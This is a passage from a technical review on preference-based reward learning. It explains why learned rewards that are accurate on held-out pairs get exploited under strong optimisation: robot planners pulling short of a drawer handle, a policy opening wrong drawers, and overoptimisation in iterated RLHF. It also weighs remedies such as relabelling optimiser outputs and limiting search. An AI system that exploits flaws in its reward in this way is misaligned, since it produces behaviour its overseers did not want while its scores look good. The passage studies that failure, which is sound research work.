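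A small amount of label noise widened the gap between accuracy and performance. When a simulated judge sampled its choices from the Bradley–Terry model, the learned rewards were at least as accurate on test pairs as those learned from perfect labels, but the agents trained on them performed far worse. EPIC, the distance between reward functions described earlier, could be equally misleading. In the feeding task, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels on recorded behaviour (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the behaviour of trained agents (0.164 against 0.130).

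Rank correlations over recorded trajectories can also fail to predict how well a learned reward trains an agent. In *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) learned rewards from videos of three differently shaped agents pushing blocks into a zone, then used them to train an agent with a fourth shape. They computed Kendall's tau between learned and true returns on 400 recorded trajectories. One method, which aligned successful and failed videos in time, had a tau of 0.61, but its agents could not get a single block close to the zone. A variant that first sorted the videos by quality had a lower tau, 0.52, but produced much better agents.

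Mattson and colleagues conclude that such correlations do not necessarily predict training results well. Their results suggest a milder conclusion, because the two learned rewards with the highest correlations (0.80 and 0.78) also produced the two best agents. All the preference labels were synthetic.

### Searching against a learned reward

Bakshi and Bose's 2026 preprint, whose drawer labels appeared earlier, ruled out poor training as a cause by not training against the learned reward at all. Instead, at every step of an episode, the robot plans its action with Model Predictive Path Integral control, which searches for action sequences that the learned reward scores highly.

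1. It takes the next 20 actions that a "cloned" policy, which imitates recorded behaviour, would carry out.
2. It creates 256 candidate sequences by adding random noise to those actions.
3. It simulates each candidate and adds up the learned reward over the 20 steps. Call this sum Ĵ.
4. It gives each candidate a weight proportional to exp(Ĵ/λ).
5. It averages the candidates using these weights, executes the first action of the average, and starts again.

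The temperature λ sets how hard the planner searches. If two candidates' sums differ by 1, the better one gets 1.4 times the other's weight at λ = 3, which the paper calls gentle search. At λ = 0.01, or hard search, the better one gets e¹⁰⁰ times the other's weight, so the top candidate effectively decides the action. In the main experiments, the planner simulated candidates with the task's exact physics, so it never mispredicted a movement.

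The learned reward came from the *Uni-RLHF* crowd labels for the HalfCheetah and Hopper, and from synthetic labels or the researchers' own blind judgements for the robot arm. The table gives average environment returns.

| | HalfCheetah, crowd labels | Hopper, crowd labels | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy without a planner | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
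| Planner with equal weights (no search) | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Learned reward, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Learned reward, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Environment reward, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

On the HalfCheetah, harder search cut the return from 480 to 262 when the planner used the learned reward. When it used the environment reward instead, harder search raised the return from 884 to 980, so the search worked and the learned reward was at fault. The return of 262 is close to the 233 that the same planner earned by averaging random variations without searching, so hard search lost the benefit of planning but did not clearly do worse than this baseline.

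The Hopper result is weaker evidence against the learned reward. With harder search, the return fell from 468 to 356 with the learned reward, but it fell further, from 575 to 396, with the environment reward. The two returns under hard search were only 40 points apart, with standard errors of 39 and 26, so the gap could be chance. The planner looks ahead only 20 steps, or 0.16 seconds on the Hopper, so it can choose a burst of speed that makes a later fall unavoidable. Most hoppers did fall before the end of the episode with harder search.

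### Why accurate drawer labels failed

The clearest failure came from the networks trained on human labels for the drawer. The labels matched the return on 97.6% of decided pairs, and the networks' accuracy on held-out pairs was 0.97, the highest in the study. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs with gentle search, but at each temperature of 0.1 or below it opened it in none of the 20. In one recorded episode, the arm made its pulling movement about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

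The accuracy of 0.97 is imprecise because it comes from only 30 pairs, one tenth of the 300. But even if the reward's true accuracy were lower, that would not explain why labels with so few errors gave worse results than noisier synthetic ones.

Bakshi and Bose looked for the cause by changing the labels on the same 300 pairs. When they ordered every pair by its return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did equally well when they left out 55 random pairs. When they instead left out the 55 pairs that the person had called ties and ordered the rest by return, the drawer never opened. The main problem was therefore the missing order of the close pairs, which the person could not tell apart, rather than the few wrong labels.

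This makes sense because the planner chooses among small variations of one plan, so most of its decisions are between close alternatives. A reward trained mainly on obvious pairs can score well on other obvious pairs and still give almost no guidance on close ones. With ten runs per condition, 6 against 0 is suggestive but not conclusive.

Harder search did not always lower the return. On a window-opening task, it raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, however many labels the networks had learned from. With 2,000 synthetic labels, it also raised the return on the drawer task (899 to 948) but lowered it on the plate task (977 to 319). On the plate task, 300 human labels led to a much higher return under hard search than synthetic labels for the same pairs (1,066 against 499), the opposite of the drawer result.

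The evidence is limited because the two researchers supplied all the human labels for the arm, most results average only ten runs, and the paper was still under submission. All the tasks were also simulated, but the losses did not depend on the planner having a perfect simulator. When it had to predict movements with a learned model, harder search still reduced the HalfCheetah's return from 377 to 255.

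### A bound on the error

Bakshi and Bose also derive how far the planner's predicted gain can be from its true gain in a single planning step. Let Jᵢ be the true return of candidate i over the 20 steps, measured in the same units as Ĵᵢ, and let eᵢ = Ĵᵢ − Jᵢ be the learned reward's error. Let wᵢ be the candidate's weight relative to equal weighting, so that wᵢ = 2 means it counts twice as much as it would without search. Then

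predicted gain − true gain = average of (wᵢ − 1)(eᵢ − ē),

where ē is the average error. An error that is the same for every candidate therefore does no harm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes, which gives

|predicted gain − true gain| ≤ σₑ × s, with s = √(average of (wᵢ − 1)²).

Here σₑ is the standard deviation of the error over the candidates, and s measures how far the planner's weights are from equal. The two sides are equal when the learned reward overrates each candidate in proportion to the extra weight it receives, so no smaller bound holds in general.

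If the planner spreads its weight equally over the best k of N candidates, s = √(N/k − 1). Suppose the learned returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and σₑ = 0.5.

| Candidates that receive weight | s | Predicted gain | Largest possible error | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 64 of 256 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 | a gain of 0.4 |
| Best 1 of 256 | 16.0 | 2.8 | 8.0 | a loss of no more than 5.2 |

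The second row describes the worst case, in which nearly all of the error falls on the selected candidate. Ordinary errors would do less damage. If they were independent of the true returns and normally distributed, picking the top candidate would still raise the true return on average, but by less than predicted.

If σₑ is at least as large as the spread of the learned returns, no weights can guarantee a gain, and the safest choice is not to search. When a least-squares fit sets the units, this happens if learned and true returns are not positively correlated across the candidates.

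Accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor predictor of that correlation. The reward trained on 500 synthetic drawer labels was 88% accurate on held-out pairs, but its returns had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns across the planner's candidates. The Hopper reward, by contrast, had a correlation with the environment reward of only 0.08 over single recorded steps but 0.66 over the candidates.

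The bound covers only the choice among 20-step plans. On the plate task, the planner's choices improved the true 20-step return in total, and the loss came after those 20 steps. A planner can therefore choose plans with good 20-step returns at every step and still produce a poor episode.

### When success and failure rise together

Researchers usually notice an exploited reward because task performance falls, but Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a case in *CriticHack* where it rose. They trained a robot policy to open the middle of several drawers, with Robometer as the reward. Robometer is a general reward model that scores camera images against a written instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's signal for completing the task raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer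 failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

Robometer looked accurate before training because, given one success and one failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. Most of the failures, however, were attempts that achieved little. When the failure was an attempt that opened the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time. Successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts together, so training replaced low-scoring attempts with both successes and wrong-drawer attempts.

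According to a rule from Luo and colleagues, a behaviour becomes more common under mild optimisation if its average learned reward exceeds the average for the behaviours it can replace. They tested the rule in nine experiments by scoring the untrained policy's attempts, and in all nine it correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would become more common. They made seven of these predictions before training. In one block-stacking setup where the rule had predicted an increase, training raised the share of wrong blocks stacked from 20% to 69%.

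The effect also appeared on a physical arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 24% of 120 trials after training with Robometer and in 10% after training with the completion signal. Robometer is a general model that was not fitted to people's judgements of this task, so the study is evidence about optimisation more than about human labels. It does show that a rising task score does not prove the learned reward is sound.

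### Labelling what the optimiser produces

The most direct remedy is to label the trajectories that optimisation produces. Bakshi and Bose trained a drawer reward on 250 labelled pairs of recordings, let the planner search against it, and used their remaining 250 labels on the resulting episodes. Under hard search, the return was 834, compared with 504 when all 500 labels came from recordings. When they also penalised candidates on which five reward networks disagreed, the return rose to 975, above the cloned policy's 898 and about as high as with 2,000 labels from recordings.

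This agrees with the 2017 experiment, in which labelling throughout training worked better than labelling only at the start. But the remedy is not reliable. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues added and labelled ten trajectories from the latest agent, then retrained both the reward and the agent. Test error stayed very low, but the agents still performed poorly. They call this a preliminary exploration and do not establish why it failed. For language models, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that repeated rounds of labelling and retraining do not completely remove overoptimisation.

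Several recent methods that report good results label the optimiser's own behaviour. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) plan towards trajectories with high predicted reward or high uncertainty in their networks, then collect labels on the results. On simulated robot-arm tasks, their method learned from fewer interactions on average than the methods they compared it with, though all the labels were synthetic. When Bakshi and Bose ran a planner modelled on UBP2 with a fixed reward, it failed to slide the plate in any of ten runs. Continued labelling may explain the difference, but the studies also differ in other ways.

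In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) also had a planner optimise a learned objective directly, and they report trajectories that matched the preferences. In a sequel, *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026) had the planner generate new trajectories for labelling and needed fewer comparisons than with random pairs.

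*MAPL* (2026) may be a stronger counterexample. It trained walking robots on rewards learned from 500 pairs of trajectories, and on every terrain their final returns matched those of robots trained on carefully tuned expert rewards. A language model, GPT-5-mini, labelled the pairs, so the result shows that optimising a learned reward can work, but not that human judgements would have worked as well.

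### Limiting the search

The other approach is to optimise less. Bakshi and Bose use their bound to choose the temperature. They rank 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates and count the share c that the learned reward orders the same way. Inverting the arcsine formula from the discussion of return variance turns this share into an estimated correlation:

ρ = sin(π(c − 1/2)).

If the learned reward orders 60 of the 100 pairs correctly, ρ is 0.31. The estimated error is √(1 − 0.31²), or 95%, of the spread in learned returns, so the planner can search only very lightly. If the learned reward orders 50 or fewer correctly, the planner doesn't search at all.

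With pairs ranked by true return, the robot succeeded in all 50 runs in each setting: the drawer with synthetic labels, the drawer with human labels, and the plate. Its returns were 840, 852 and 959, or 86–95% of the cloned policy's returns. The rule therefore prevented the failures, but the robot would have had higher returns in these settings without a planner. With the human drawer labels, the rule always resulted in no search. On the Hopper, the rule brought a small gain (539 against 502).

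On a real robot, a person would have to rank the 100 pairs. When the person who had labelled the training data ranked them, the rule relied too heavily on the learned reward, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it opened in all 10. With the first person's rankings, it opened in all 10 after a correction for the many ties, which had inflated the agreement on the remaining pairs. The result also supports using judges who did not supply the training labels.

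Penalties for uncertainty were less dependable. Penalising disagreement among five networks raised the drawer return under hard search from 504 to 801 with synthetic labels, but with human labels the drawer opened in only 1 of 10 runs. Networks trained on the same labels can share a mistake, and a penalty on disagreement doesn't catch it. When Tien and colleagues subtracted a penalty for behaviour unlike the recordings, their agents did even worse because they exploited the network used to compute the penalty.

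### Two failures behind a falling return

When optimising a learned reward more strongly lowers the environment return, either the learned reward no longer matches what people want, or people want something other than what the return measures.

Synthetic labels rule out the second explanation, so the experiments by Tien and colleagues and Mattson and colleagues, as well as the 2017 experiment with early labels, show failures of the learned reward alone. The human labels for the drawer task nearly rule it out too. The judges almost always agreed with the return when they made a choice, and they are very unlikely to have wanted the arm to pull at the air in front of the handle.

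The HalfCheetah result is more ambiguous. The crowd was told to put a steady gait before distance, and its labels matched the return on only 73% of pairs. A reward that captured this priority perfectly could produce steadier, slower cheetahs as the search intensified, lowering the return in a way the crowd would approve of. Bakshi and Bose scored the cheetahs only by their return, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 480 to 262 people would have minded.

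Two further experiments could distinguish between the explanations. The first would relabel the crowd's pairs by return and repeat the search. If the return fell just as far, people's preferences could not be the cause. In the second, new judges would compare cheetahs from gentle and hard search without seeing their returns. If they preferred those from gentle search, the learned reward would have stopped matching people's preferences, whereas the opposite result would mean that the return was a worse guide than the learned reward to what people want.

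Repeating the second experiment at several temperatures would help distinguish the two failures. People's disagreement with the return is already present in recorded trajectories, so researchers can measure it before any optimisation, but a fault in the learned reward may appear only in trajectories that the search produces. Suppose new judges agree with the return on 70% of pairs at every temperature, while their agreement with the learned reward falls from 85% under gentle search to 55% under hard search. This would mean that people disagreed with the return from the start and that the harder search exposed errors in the learned reward.
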